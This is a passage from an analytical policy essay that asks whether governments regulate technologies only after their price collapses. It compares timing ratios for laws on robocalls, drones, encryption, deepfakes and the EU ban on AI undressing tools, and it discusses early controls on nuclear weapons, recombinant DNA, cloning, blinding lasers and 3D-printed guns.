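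The European Union's ban has a clearer link to Grok. The changes to the *AI Act* that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 did not include a ban on undressing tools. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that member states added one in March 2026 and the European Parliament put forward its own version. Both came within three months of the flood of images on X. The final text became law in July and has applied since 2 December.

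The EU AI Act's new ban prohibits selling or using an AI system that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent, or that makes child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). A general-purpose tool like Grok is not automatically exempt. The ban covers providers when such images are a system's intended purpose or a foreseeable and reproducible result, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

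Three days is too short to show whether undressing sites will leave the European market. The Commission is still taking comments on its draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, as Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports. In the United States, 12 services were still running in May, which suggests that many operators won't leave until someone acts against them individually. A small foreign website with no European office has much less to fear from a fine than xAI does.

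### China acted earlier

China regulated deepfakes years before the United States had a federal law on them. In November 2019 three Chinese agencies issued rules that required labels on deepfake audio and video and banned the use of deepfakes for fake news. Broader rules, in effect since January 2023, require providers to label realistic AI-made media, verify users' identities, and tell users to get permission from anyone whose face or voice they edit.

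These rules look less anticipatory given what had already happened in China. In August 2019, a free Chinese app called ZAO let people put their face into a film scene with a single photograph, and it topped Apple's Chinese download chart within days. Officials summoned its owner over privacy concerns the following week. The first rules came less than three months later, so China may have acted earlier partly because an easy tool became popular there earlier.

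That can't be the whole explanation, because Chinese legislators were already considering a civil code clause against forging people's likenesses in April 2019, four months before ZAO appeared. The Chinese government also controls what people can publish much more tightly than Western governments do, and fake news threatened that control, so it had a reason to act whether or not deepfakes were cheap.

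### The dates and the verdict

Computer-generated child abuse images need separate dates from deepfakes of real people, because Congress began to regulate them so much earlier.

| | Computer-generated child abuse images | Deepfakes of real people |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | By 1996 | 1997 |
| Cost collapse | 2022 | 2023 |
| Mass access | Unknown | 2023, undressing websites |
| First law | 1996, federal statute | 2019, state statutes |
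| Main law | 2003, federal statute | 2025, federal statute |
| First enforcement against suppliers | None known | 2024, San Francisco's suit against undressing websites |
| First enforcement against ordinary users | By 2024, Wisconsin prosecution | By 2026, federal arrests |
| Timing ratio, first law | Below 1 | 0.85 |
| Timing ratio, main law | Below 1 | 1.08 |

The *Take It Down Act* came two years after the cost collapse. Its ratio ranges from 1.0 to 1.17 when the assumed date of the collapse is moved two years either way, so it only just follows the fall in price. The EU ban has a ratio of 1.12, which stays above 1 in the same test. If the count starts from the Reddit videos of 2017, the Act's ratio rises to 1.33 and that of the first state laws falls to 0.33. If the collapse is dated to DeepNude in 2019, the first state laws came that same year and the federal Act six years later.

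The main American and European laws on deepfakes of real people therefore support the weak form of the claim, as do the state counts. The laws of 1996, 2003 and 2019 are evidence against it, although prosecutors seem to have had little need to use the older ones against AI images until the software became free.

The evidence supports the strong form with more qualifications. Undressing software had been cheap for about six years when Grok began to edit photographs, so a low price alone did not produce the EU ban. Legislators reacted to a scandal on one of the world's largest platforms. Yet the scandal depended on price, because casual users made so many of the pictures, and apparently fewer of them did so once X charged $8. If X had charged from the start, the EU might well have left the ban out of its July law.

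## What do the five histories show when set side by side?

The five histories contain eleven targets of regulation, since several technologies had more than one use or price history. The table lists the year of each step, with its timing ratio in brackets. "By" marks the earliest known case, so the first may have come sooner. A dash means there is no firm date.

| Target | First shown | Cost collapse | First law | Main law | Enforcement against suppliers | Enforcement against users |
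|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic diallers | 1976 | 1988 | 1978 (0.17) | 1991 (1.25) | – | – |
| Internet calling | 1995 | 2008 | 2009 (1.08) | 2019 (1.85) | – | – |
| Cloned voices in calls | 2016 | 2023 | 2024 (1.14) | 2024 (1.14) | – | 2024 (1.14) |
| Digital tape | 1987 | None by 2005 | 1992 (below 0.28) | 1992 (below 0.28) | 1990 (below 0.17) | None |
| Songs online | 1993 | 1999 | 1997 (0.67) | 1998 (0.83) | By 1998 (0.83) | 1999 (1.00) |
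| Business drones | 1999 | 2013 | 2007 (0.57) | 2016 (1.21) | – | 2013 (1.00) |
| Hobby drones | 1999 | 2013 | 2015 (1.14) | 2018 (1.36) | By 2018 (1.36) | By 2014 (1.07) |
| Encryption exports | 1977 | 1995 | 1978 (0.06) | 1992 (0.83) | 1978 (0.06) | None known |
| Police access to encrypted data | 1991 | 2014 | 2000 (0.39) | 2016 (1.09) | By 2013 (0.96) | By 2009 (0.78) |
| Computer-made child abuse images | By 1996 | 2022 | 1996 (below 1) | 2003 (below 1) | None known | By 2024 (above 1) |
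| Deepfakes of real people | 1997 | 2023 | 2019 (0.85) | 2025 (1.08) | 2024 (1.04) | By 2026 (1.12) |

### Laws and enforcement compared

Eight of the eleven first laws came before the cost collapse, and seven of the eleven main laws came after it. The median first law passed six years before the collapse, and the median main law two years after. Legislators seem to experiment with regulation while a technology is expensive and regulate it seriously once it is cheap.

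Much of that contrast arises because a main law can't come before the first law. Suppose each target gets two laws, and each law is independently as likely to fall before the collapse as after it. The earlier law will come after the collapse 25% of the time, and the later one 75% of the time. In the nine targets where the first and main laws differ, the actual shares are 22% and 67%. Main laws fit the claim better than first laws, but by no more than chance would produce.

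Enforcement against ordinary users fits better than either kind of law. Of the seven dated cases, four came after the collapse, two in the same year and one before. Six of the seven fell within three years of it. By contrast, four of the six cases of enforcement against suppliers came before the collapse.

The good fit for users is also partly automatic, because police can hardly prosecute ordinary users before there are any. Better evidence comes from laws that officials rarely or never used until the technology spread. The FAA did little to enforce its 2007 ban on business drones until 2013, the year the price collapsed, and British ministers waited seven years to activate their power to demand encryption keys.

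### Moving the collapse by two years

Dating each collapse two years earlier or later changes many of the verdicts. A ratio that reaches exactly 1 counts as a change here.

| Action | Always before the collapse | Always after it | Verdict changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First laws | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Main laws | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Enforcement against suppliers | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Enforcement against users | 1 | 1 | 5 |

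None of the five first laws reliably comes after the price collapse. With a later date, the ratio drops to 0.93 for internet calling and 0.89 for cloned voices, and it can equal 1 for hobby drones and online songs.

The four main laws that always come after the price collapse all concern robocalls or drones. File sharing, encryption and synthetic media each have a main law that always comes before it. The main laws on cloned voices, online songs, police access and deepfakes do not consistently come before or after it.

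Therefore, only two of the five histories pass the test for the weak form, which needed at least three. But the main laws don't refute the weak form, since most of their ratios are above 1.

The main laws can be grouped by who felt threatened at least as well as by price. Four came before prices collapsed. Record companies wanted two of these, and an intelligence agency wanted a third. Of the seven later laws, only the one on police access mainly protected a powerful institution, and most of the others protected scattered members of the public. This fits Olson's argument about small groups with large stakes, though it is easy to find such a pattern in eleven laws when the outcomes are already known.

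### When the triggers came apart

Cost, users, victims and news coverage usually move together. The most useful moments are the ones when they didn't.

| Moment | What changed | What did not | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialling machines, 1978 | Public alarm grew | Few machines were in use | Five state laws |
| Digital tape, 1987 | Record companies foresaw losses | Recorders stayed expensive and rare | Bills in Congress that year |
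| Encryption, 1995–2000 | Cost fell and use spread | Businesses were not asking for limits | Looser export controls |
| Hobby drones, 2015 | Owners multiplied | Reports of danger per drone stayed about level | Compulsory registration |
| Election deepfakes, 2019 | Fear of interference grew | No deepfake had disrupted a US election | Laws in California and Texas |
| Undressing software, 2019–2025 | The price fell to almost nothing | No scandal hit a major platform | No EU ban on the tools |
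| Grok, early January 2026 | Users, victims and coverage jumped | Undressing software was already cheap | Official action within days |
| Grok, from 8 January 2026 | X began to charge | Coverage stayed intense | A formal British investigation four days later |

Governments acted several times without a fall in price. For instance, *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (2021) traces the 2019 election laws to the lessons of 2016 and describes legislators acting before deepfakes could become a problem. Undressing software became cheaper, but the lower price alone did not lead to an EU ban. The registration of hobby drones is the clearest case of officials reacting to the number of users.

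California's case is close to a controlled comparison. On 22 February 1978, the California Public Utilities Commission opened two inquiries, one into automatic diallers and the other into sales calls in general. It restricted diallers that year, but in November 1981 it declined to add restrictions on live callers. *Decision 93731* (1981) explains the difference. Diallers had made it possible to "mass-produce the solicitation call", so the commission expected an intolerable increase in calls and acted without waiting for the legislature.

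Live callers mostly worked from a directory arranged by street address, and anyone could ask to be left out of it. As many as a quarter of the households in the ordinary phone book were missing from the street directory, and the commission had received no complaints that those households were getting more calls.

The same agency therefore treated the same nuisance differently because it expected machines to make calling cheap. The comparison isn't perfect, since a machine dialling at random also reached people who had taken their numbers out of the directory. The FCC also relied on a forecast of use, but it predicted that the same machines would make only a few interstate sales calls, so it declined to act in May 1980.

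News coverage is harder to separate from harm. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two using 296 deepfake incidents reported between March 2017 and September 2025. They adjusted the monthly counts for web searches about deepfakes and for the popularity of eight free software projects, a rough measure of how available the tools were. The raw counts stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023, but the adjusted series had already shifted upwards in March 2022.

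If that is right, then before most states had passed a law, harm was growing faster than the tools were spreading. But software popularity among programmers is a weak measure of how many people were making deepfakes, and the incident data came from news reports.

### Five technologies that became common

Robocalls, file sharing, drones, encryption and synthetic media are all famous because they became common. A sample like that can make regulators seem to respond to falling prices even if they don't.

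Suppose legislators take 12 years to regulate any new technology, whatever it costs. If 20 out of 100 technologies become cheap after 10 years, all 20 will have a ratio of 1.2. Someone who studied only those 20 would conclude that governments wait for low prices, because they would miss the other 80, which were regulated at the same age while still expensive.

Research on how laws spread has a similar problem. In *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*, Mallinson and Jansa (2025) describe a "pro-innovation bias" in their field. Most studies cover policies that many states adopted, while failures get less attention, such as the Health Care Compact, an agreement that only four states had joined when researchers examined it.

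The bias also leaves out successful early laws. If a government bans a technology while it is rare and the ban works, the technology never becomes common enough to appear on a list like this one. Digital tape is the only one of the eleven targets that never became cheap, partly because the industry campaigned for a law.

### More laws every year

Laws on new technology have become more frequent for many reasons, so a late law may not be a response to anything recent. *Regulating AI* (2026) reports that states had enacted one AI-related law in 2016 and more than 131 by 2024. If an AI tool became cheap in 2023, many laws were likely to follow soon afterwards, whether or not legislators considered its price.

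The passage of time can produce the pattern even without that growth. Suppose a legislature has a 3% chance of passing a law in each year after a technology's first demonstration, and the price collapses in year 10 without affecting that chance. By year 30, it will have passed a law before the collapse in 26% of cases and after it in 34%. The collapse will therefore have come first for 56% of the laws, because 20 of the 30 years fall after it. If the number of technology laws passed each year also grows, the share will be higher.

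A fairer test would measure deepfake laws as a share of all state laws on AI. If that share jumped in 2023 and 2024, it would suggest a cause specific to deepfakes.

### States that copy one another

American states also borrow laws. Matthews and Boehmke (2026), in *Researchers in the Laboratories of Democracy*, list four main ways one state's choice affects another's: imitation, learning, coercion and competition. They stress that when states act in parallel, this doesn't prove they influenced each other, since all of them may be reacting to the same outside change.

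When states copy each other's laws, the number of states with a given law tends to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off, even if the technology doesn't get cheaper. Suppose three of the 50 states have a law, and the number of new adoptions each year is 0.8 times the number of states that have it, times the share of states that don't. The yearly totals would be 3, 5, 9, 15, 23, 33, 42 and 47.

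Real laws can spread even faster. According to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024), all 50 states adopted Amber Alerts, which are public notices about abducted children, within six years. Organisations also speed up the spread of laws by giving legislators ready-made "model bills" to copy.

The number of states with dialler laws roughly follows an S-curve. Five states had one in 1978 and at least 21 did in 1988. More than 40 had restricted the machines or telemarketing by 1991, and the Los Angeles Times' *Court Won't Let Autodialers Off the Hook* put the number with dialler laws at 43 in 1996. Falling machine prices could explain the rapid growth in the middle of the curve, but so could states copying each other's laws.

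The number of state deepfake laws rose too abruptly for steady copying between states to be the whole explanation. States had passed about 31 by the end of 2023 and then passed about 79 more in 2024, or roughly 2.5 new laws for each existing one. At that rate, the roughly four laws in place in 2019 would have grown to 49 by 2021, well above the actual total two years later. Yanora (2024), in *Ballotpedia launches Artificial Intelligence Deepfake Legislation Tracker*, reports a similar jump in bills, from an average of 28 a year between 2019 and 2023 to 294 in 2024.

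Something else must have changed around 2023, possibly cheap tools, scandals or a presidential election. Legislators also had existing statutes they could amend. By 2023, 48 states had laws on the abuse of intimate images, according to *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026).

Copying can also delay the main law. *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law* (Connor and Clauset, 2018) examined 170 policies that began in the states, 81 of which became national. On average, about 25 states had adopted a policy before it became national, but the number was spread almost evenly from 1 to 49.

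The growing number of states with a policy was a reasonable guide to when it would become national, but the wealth, ideology and location of the first adopters did little to predict whether it would. Congress acted on diallers after more than 40 states had passed limits on them, and on deepfakes in a year when the number of states with a deepfake law reached 47. The federal laws' ratios above 1 may therefore partly measure how long state laws took to accumulate.

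### A simple rate model

Instead of asking whether a law came before or after the collapse, we can ask what raises the chance of a law in any given year. A simple version has three parts:

**yearly chance of a law = a + b × (number of tenfold increases in users above 1,000) + c × (major incidents in the past two years)**

Here *a* is the chance that comes from the technology merely existing, *b* is the effect of wider use and *c* is the effect of scandals. In this invented example, *a* is 2 percentage points, *b* is 3 and *c* is 20.

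| Situation | Yearly chance | Chance of a law within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 users, no incident | 2% | 4% |
| A million users, no incident | 11% | 21% |
| 1,000 users, one incident | 22% | 39% |
| A million users, one incident | 31% | 52% |

The value of *a* should be large if governments respond to first demonstrations, *b* if they respond to popularity, and *c* if they wait for scandals. Price is missing because lower prices mostly affect regulation by adding users, who then cause incidents. To test the strong form directly, a researcher would add price and check whether cheaper technologies get laws sooner than expensive ones with the same number of users.

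One early law doesn't refute the claim, because with these values in the model, a technology that stays rare for ten years without an incident still has an 18% chance of getting a law in that time.

For the ten targets with a known year of first demonstration, the table of dates allows a crude estimate of how often governments passed main laws before and after costs collapsed. Before the collapses, the targets spent a combined 134 years without a main law, and governments passed three, a rate of about 2% a year. After the collapses, governments passed seven in 27 such years, or 26% a year. If every collapse is dated two years earlier or later, the rate after the collapses is still at least seven times the rate before them.

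This supports the weak form better than the ratios do, because it accounts for how long most technologies stay expensive. First laws point the same way. Their rate was 8% a year before the collapse, but only three came afterwards, too few to give a useful rate.

The 26% rate is almost certainly too high because it includes only targets that eventually got a law. Adding five cheap technologies that each went unregulated for 20 years would cut it to under 6%. The years after a price collapse also come later, when the technology is older and legislatures are passing more technology laws anyway.

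### What a real estimate would need

The usual method is event history analysis, which Mallinson and Jansa describe in detail. It uses one row of data per state per year, and a state drops out once it adopts the law. For this question, each row would need:

- the cost of a usable result, including time and skill
- the number of users and victims
- recent incidents, and news coverage as a separate figure
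- the share of other states that already have the law
- the calendar year

The sample would have to include technologies that never became cheap and cheap ones that nobody regulated. It may also need to cover different economic conditions, since in the Niskanen Center's *Making AI Policy* the political scientist Srinivas Parinandi describes "economic cyclicality" in states' adoption of AI policy.

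Eleven targets are far too few to estimate all this. Mallinson and Jansa took 83 policies that at least 42 states had adopted and reran the same model as more states adopted each one. The estimated influence of neighbouring states swung widely until about 20 states had adopted, and it was statistically significant at any point for only 22 of the 83 policies. There are enough state laws on diallers and deepfakes to attempt an estimate, and Public Citizen's *Tracker* already gives dates for many of the election laws, but nobody has matching yearly figures for users.

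Incident data may be the weakest part. Abraham and colleagues also studied self-driving cars, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision. They compared the risk phases suggested by a database of news reports with those suggested by the official reports. Agreement was 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers who build a model on news reports could therefore mistake the effect of publicity for the effect of harm. With compulsory incident reports and a measure of use, such as miles driven, they could estimate the two effects separately.

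## Which technologies were controlled while still rare and costly?

Ten of the eleven targets in the five histories became cheap, so they can't show how governments treat technologies that stay expensive. The cases below come from a search for technologies that were controlled while few people could use them. They can show that early control happens and what helps it succeed, but not how often governments manage it.

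### The atomic bomb

The public learned of the atomic bomb on 6 August 1945, when the United States dropped one on Hiroshima. The project had cost about $2 billion, and no other country had a bomb. Less than a year later, Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. In the opening section, Congress acknowledged that the effects of civilian atomic energy "cannot now be determined" and that the law would need revision.

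The Act restricted each stage of production:

- **Ore:** Once uranium or thorium had left the ground, anyone who wanted to transfer or export more than a trivial amount needed a licence.
- **Bomb material:** The government took ownership of all plutonium and enriched uranium in the country and compensated previous owners. Researchers could borrow some, but never enough for a bomb.
- **Factories:** Only the government could own a plant that made bomb material, apart from research facilities too small to produce a bomb's worth in a reasonable time.

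Congress let companies run reactors under licence from 1954 and own nuclear fuel from 1964. American rules are still based on the 1954 version of the law, according to the National Academies' *The McMahon Act*. The 1946 Act came one year after Hiroshima, and 81 years after Hiroshima no private buyer can afford a bomb, so the Act's timing ratio is at most 1/81, or about 0.01.

Secrecy about bomb designs turned out to matter less than control of the material. In the mid-1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. Their design would probably have worked, but they had no plutonium to build it. The Act also had no power over foreign governments, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952.

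### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA joins genes from different species. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how a younger scientist, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object that the combined DNA might grow in bacteria that live in the human gut. Many molecular biologists had little training in handling germs, and some still drew up virus cultures by mouth, with only a cotton plug for protection. Berg postponed the experiment.

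In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues put a gene for antibiotic resistance into gut bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking everyone to stop two kinds of experiment. As *Trust in Science* explains, one kind gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. Everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

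About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed to resume work under strict conditions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, turned these into guidelines in 1976. They set two kinds of protection for each experiment:

1. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, with airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out.
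2. Biological containment relied on weakened bacteria. At the middle level, only about one in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory, so a spill of 10 billion would leave about 100 alive.

Congress considered several bills to regulate genetic engineering research and passed none. The NIH could enforce its guidelines anyway because it funded most of the research and could withdraw the money. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, debated a total ban in 1976 and settled for an ordinance the next year. The NIH then relaxed its rules as "dangers of genetic engineering failed to materialize", according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015).

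The technique was rare in 1974, but it was never as expensive as a bomb. A trained biochemist needed little more than ordinary laboratory equipment and the right enzymes, so scientists could easily foresee its spread. Price may therefore have played some part, though Pollack's objection concerned what a single experiment might do.

### Cloned humans and edited babies

Human cloning is a clearer case of governments reacting to a first demonstration. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult sheep's cell. Within about ten days President Clinton banned federal funding for cloning people. In January 1998 a Council of Europe treaty forbidding human cloning opened for signature, and California's ban took effect. Nobody had cloned a person, and nothing suggested that doing so was about to become cheap.

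Alarm about human cloning did not lead to a law in every country. The US House of Representatives voted for a national ban in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate could not agree on whether to allow cloned embryos for research. In Britain, a judge ruled in November 2001 that the country's 1990 law on embryos did not cover cloned ones, and within three weeks Parliament banned implanting them.

No one has produced a confirmed human clone, but bans may have had little to do with it, because few people want to clone a human and the procedure remains difficult and dangerous. The Scottish team that cloned Dolly the sheep needed 277 reconstructed eggs and 13 surrogate ewes to produce one lamb. If a human clone took as many eggs, and each donor were paid $10,000 for 12, the eggs alone would cost about $230,000. Most surrogates would also lose their pregnancies or never conceive.

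Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants can inherit. In 2003 Chinese health rules forbade editing embryos meant for pregnancy, but the rules carried no criminal penalty. CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point, made editing cheap from about 2013. In 2015 leading scientists asked colleagues not to use it on such embryos. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui nevertheless announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV.

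In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui, who had created the first gene-edited babies, to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. In March 2021 China made implanting gene-edited embryos a crime, with a maximum sentence of seven years. By late 2025 American start-ups were raising money for research on embryo editing, although Congress has barred the FDA since 2015 from reviewing any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. China's earlier rule failed to prevent the first births, but the stronger law came while hardly anyone was attempting to create gene-edited babies.

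### Blinding lasers

Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1973. When it tried again with Switzerland at a Red Cross conference in 1986, most governments thought such weapons were science fiction, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996). The Red Cross then held four meetings of experts to establish what the lasers did to eyes and whether armies were likely to buy them.

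By 1995 eight countries had reportedly worked on laser weapons, but Human Rights Watch believed that none had reached full production. At an arms fair that spring, a Chinese company advertised a portable laser "to injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could destroy a retina from 3,000 feet. *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995) reported an initial contract of $12 million for 20 units, or $600,000 each. Human Rights Watch put the order at 50 units, which would make the price $240,000 each.

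Nine years of warnings had achieved little, but the prospect of sales changed governments' minds while these laser weapons were still rare and expensive. Doswald-Beck writes that the two products ended "a certain indifference" among ministries that had expected such weapons only in the distant future. The ban therefore came before mass access, but it was not simply a response to a demonstration.

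The United States opposed a ban on blinding lasers until 1 September 1995, three weeks before the negotiations opened in Vienna. Members of Congress and Human Rights Watch had campaigned for a change in the US position. A Pentagon official told Arkin that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for blinding people. Governments adopted the treaty on 13 October. It prohibits using or transferring lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but not making them. Ten countries wanted to ban production too, while four objected that this would require inspections. The treaty also allows incidental blinding by lasers that measure distances or target optical equipment.

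The protocol on blinding laser weapons has 110 parties, including China, Russia and the United States, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions*. *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof, 2015) called it the most successful ban on a new type of weapon and said that no state had ever used one in armed conflict. That may be slightly too generous. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) reported that, according to the Red Cross, a flash from an Iraqi bunker had blinded an American soldier in 1991. The Washington Free Beacon reported that Chinese media later showed several laser guns, including one identified as a blinding weapon. The treaty doesn't prohibit making or showing such a gun.

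The same Vienna conference deadlocked on land mines, which could cost as little as $3 each and were already in the ground by the millions. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, noted that some of the countries that had suffered most from mines had not joined the convention. In 1997, governments that wanted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines negotiated one separately, but China, Russia and the United States did not sign it. Governments thus found it easier to give up an expensive weapon they hardly used than a cheap one their armies relied on.

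### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a person deciding. One example, the US Navy's Phalanx gun, has been in service since 1980 and can detect and shoot down incoming missiles by itself. Campaigners launched a drive to ban more general versions in April 2013, and governments began discussing them in May 2014, according to *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015). The talks took place under the convention that produced the laser ban.

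On 21 November 2026, governments agreed to spend 2027 and 2028 drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, but they have not decided whether the rules will be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 98 countries supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement. But the UN arms convention's 128 members decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia opposed a treaty mandate.

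The need for consensus can't fully explain the delay, since the laser ban needed it too. Eleven years earlier, Crootof compared blinding lasers with autonomous weapons, using twelve conditions that tend to help a weapons ban succeed. Armies could give up blinding lasers easily because they had other ways to disable an enemy, and everyone knew what the ban covered. Autonomous weapons were harder to give up because they can react faster than people and go where people would die, and nobody agreed on where ordinary automation ends. Crootof thought only one of the twelve conditions, the involvement of campaign groups, clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons.

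Diplomats discussed the technology early, but their talks did not lead to early controls, and it became cheaper in the meantime. By 2024 both sides in Ukraine were fitting small attack drones with software that could follow a target after the pilot lost contact.

### Approval before sale

Regulators control some technologies early because the law already forbids selling them without permission. In 1983, the engineer and lawyer Peter Huber called agencies that grant such permission "gatekeepers" and agencies that look for dangerous products already in use "exorcists". A new drug stays off the market until a gatekeeper approves it, but a product already in use stays on sale while an exorcist delays.

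A new drug must therefore pass tests before patients can buy it, and a new airliner needs a safety certificate before it can carry passengers. When researchers developed gene therapies, Congress did not have to decide whether to regulate them. The timing ratio for gene therapies would be below zero if we dated control to the older drug law. If we date it to the first approved human trial, as the rule on extending old statutes suggests, control and access began at the same time.

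Licensing requirements themselves usually came late. Congress required safety evidence for new drugs in 1938, after a poisonous liquid medicine killed more than 100 people. It strengthened the system in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. These laws responded to disasters with older products, but they controlled later ones from the start.

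The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulating on the Technological Margin* (2017) argues that requiring approval before sale delays useful products and protects established companies, which then lobby to keep newcomers out. It also discusses Adam Thierer, who thinks governments should allow new technologies by default but accepts that the case for precaution is strongest where harm could be catastrophic and irreversible. Licensing can miss some harms. *Regulatory Capacity* notes that side effects of a gene therapy may appear only years after treatment.

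### Printed guns

Of these technologies, 3D-printed guns drew the fastest response, but that response achieved the least. In early May 2013 Cody Wilson, a law student in Texas, fired a plastic pistol he had made mostly on a second-hand 3D printer costing $8,000. He published the design files online. Within days, the State Department told him to take them down because he might have exported arms without a licence. Customs officials had used the same legal theory against PGP.

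Wilson complied, but people had already downloaded the files more than 100,000 times, and copies stayed on file-sharing sites. He sued in 2015. The government settled in 2018 and agreed to let him publish, but several states persuaded a judge to block the settlement. Since 2020 a Commerce Department rule has required a licence to post files that a printer can turn directly into a gun. By then a basic printer cost about $200, and hobbyists had designed much better weapons.

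The timing ratio for the 2013 order is zero because officials acted in the year of the first demonstration. A low ratio doesn't indicate whether a control works. The order may have discouraged some companies from hosting the files, but it couldn't recall copies already shared, and it gave Wilson a lot of free publicity.

### Cheap, harmful and lightly regulated

Some technologies stay cheap, harmful and lightly regulated for decades, which suggests that falling prices do not reliably lead to laws. Online people-search services are one example. They combine public records and commercial data into profiles that anyone can buy, which removes the kind of practical barrier that Surden described in paper court files.

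In 1999 a man in New Hampshire paid an internet search company about $150 for details about Amy Boyer, including where she worked. He drove there and killed her. In 2003 the state's highest court ruled that such a company could be liable under ordinary negligence law. A bill named after her failed in Congress. Federal law restricts some sources of personal data, such as driving licence records, and a few states, including Vermont and California, regulate data brokers. But in May 2025 the federal consumer finance regulator withdrew a proposed rule that would have limited sales of sensitive data.

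People-search services were cheap, had many users and were linked to at least one widely reported murder. But their victims were scattered, while banks, insurers and other large companies bought data from the same industry. This counts against the strong form of the claim and better fits Olson's account of organised interests.

### The conditions of early control

The number of possible users in the table is approximate, because secret programmes and private laboratories are hard to count.

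| Technology | First demonstration | Early control | Who could use it then | Did the control last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 1945 | 1946, US statute | One government | Yes in the US, in looser form |
| Recombinant DNA | 1973 | 1974 pause, 1976 guidelines | A small number of laboratories | Relaxed as fears faded |
| Human cloning | 1997, in sheep only | 1997–98, funding limit and bans | Nobody | Yes |
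| Heritable gene editing | 2018, first births | 2003, Chinese health rules | Specialist fertility laboratories | Broken in 2018, then strengthened |
| Blinding lasers | By 1991, prototypes | 1995, treaty | About eight countries | Mostly |
| Autonomous weapons | 1980, ship defence | None | A few armed forces | – |
| 3D-printed guns | 2013 | 2013, order to remove files | Owners of costly printers | No |

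Molecular biologists could negotiate in one room because there were so few of them, but rivals can be harder to control than colleagues, even when there are fewer of them. In June 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, it proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear work everywhere. The Soviet Union refused because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the new system was running.

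A *chokepoint*, a small set of firms or inputs that a technology depends on, works only while those who control it know what buyers are doing. Bomb material is the best example, but India made the device for its first nuclear test, in 1974, with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Supplier countries then tightened their export rules together. Wilson's gun had no comparable chokepoint once the files were public.

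State ownership helped control uranium because a thief has to move a physical object. It protects software less well. The NSA kept a secret method of breaking into Windows computers for its own use until hackers published it in April 2017. The next month, criminals used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment.

An existing licensing requirement can fail to control a product that falls outside its legal category. From 2008, the FDA tried to stop imports of electronic cigarettes by treating them as unapproved drug devices. A federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that most were tobacco products, and the agency did not bring them under its tobacco rules until 2016. By 2019, more than a quarter of American high school students said they had vaped in the past month. Regulators can also choose not to apply a requirement,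 as the FAA did when it exempted hobby aircraft from registration.

Vivid moral alarm seems to work best when people are asked to give up something they don't much need. It accompanied the bans on cloning and blinding lasers, but it has also accompanied 13 years of talks about "killer robots" without producing a ban. The Church forbade the use of crossbows against fellow Christians in 1139, but armies kept using them.

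In 1974, scientists succeeded in limiting recombinant DNA experiments because nearly everyone who could do them respected the people asking for limits, and soon also depended on the NIH for money. Scientists made a similar request about editing human embryos in 2015, but He Jiankui ignored it. Also in 2015, prominent technologists and scientists, including Stephen Hawking, signed an open letter against autonomous weapons, but armies did not depend on the signatories for approval or funding.

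## How much warning does a falling price give?

Anyone can watch a price fall for years, so governments could in principle see mass use coming and prepare for it. This is difficult because most users arrive near the end of the fall.

### Why use can rise suddenly

Suppose 100 organisations could spend $10 million on some task. The number that could spend $1 million depends on how many smaller budgets there are. The sizes of companies and of large fortunes roughly follow a power law, in which the number of possible buyers grows by the same factor every time the price falls tenfold:

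**number who can pay = constant ÷ price^a**

A tenfold price cut therefore multiplies the number who can pay by 10^a. The exponent *a* is about 1 for the sizes of American companies, which gives a multiplier of about 10, and about 1.5 for the largest fortunes, which gives about 32.

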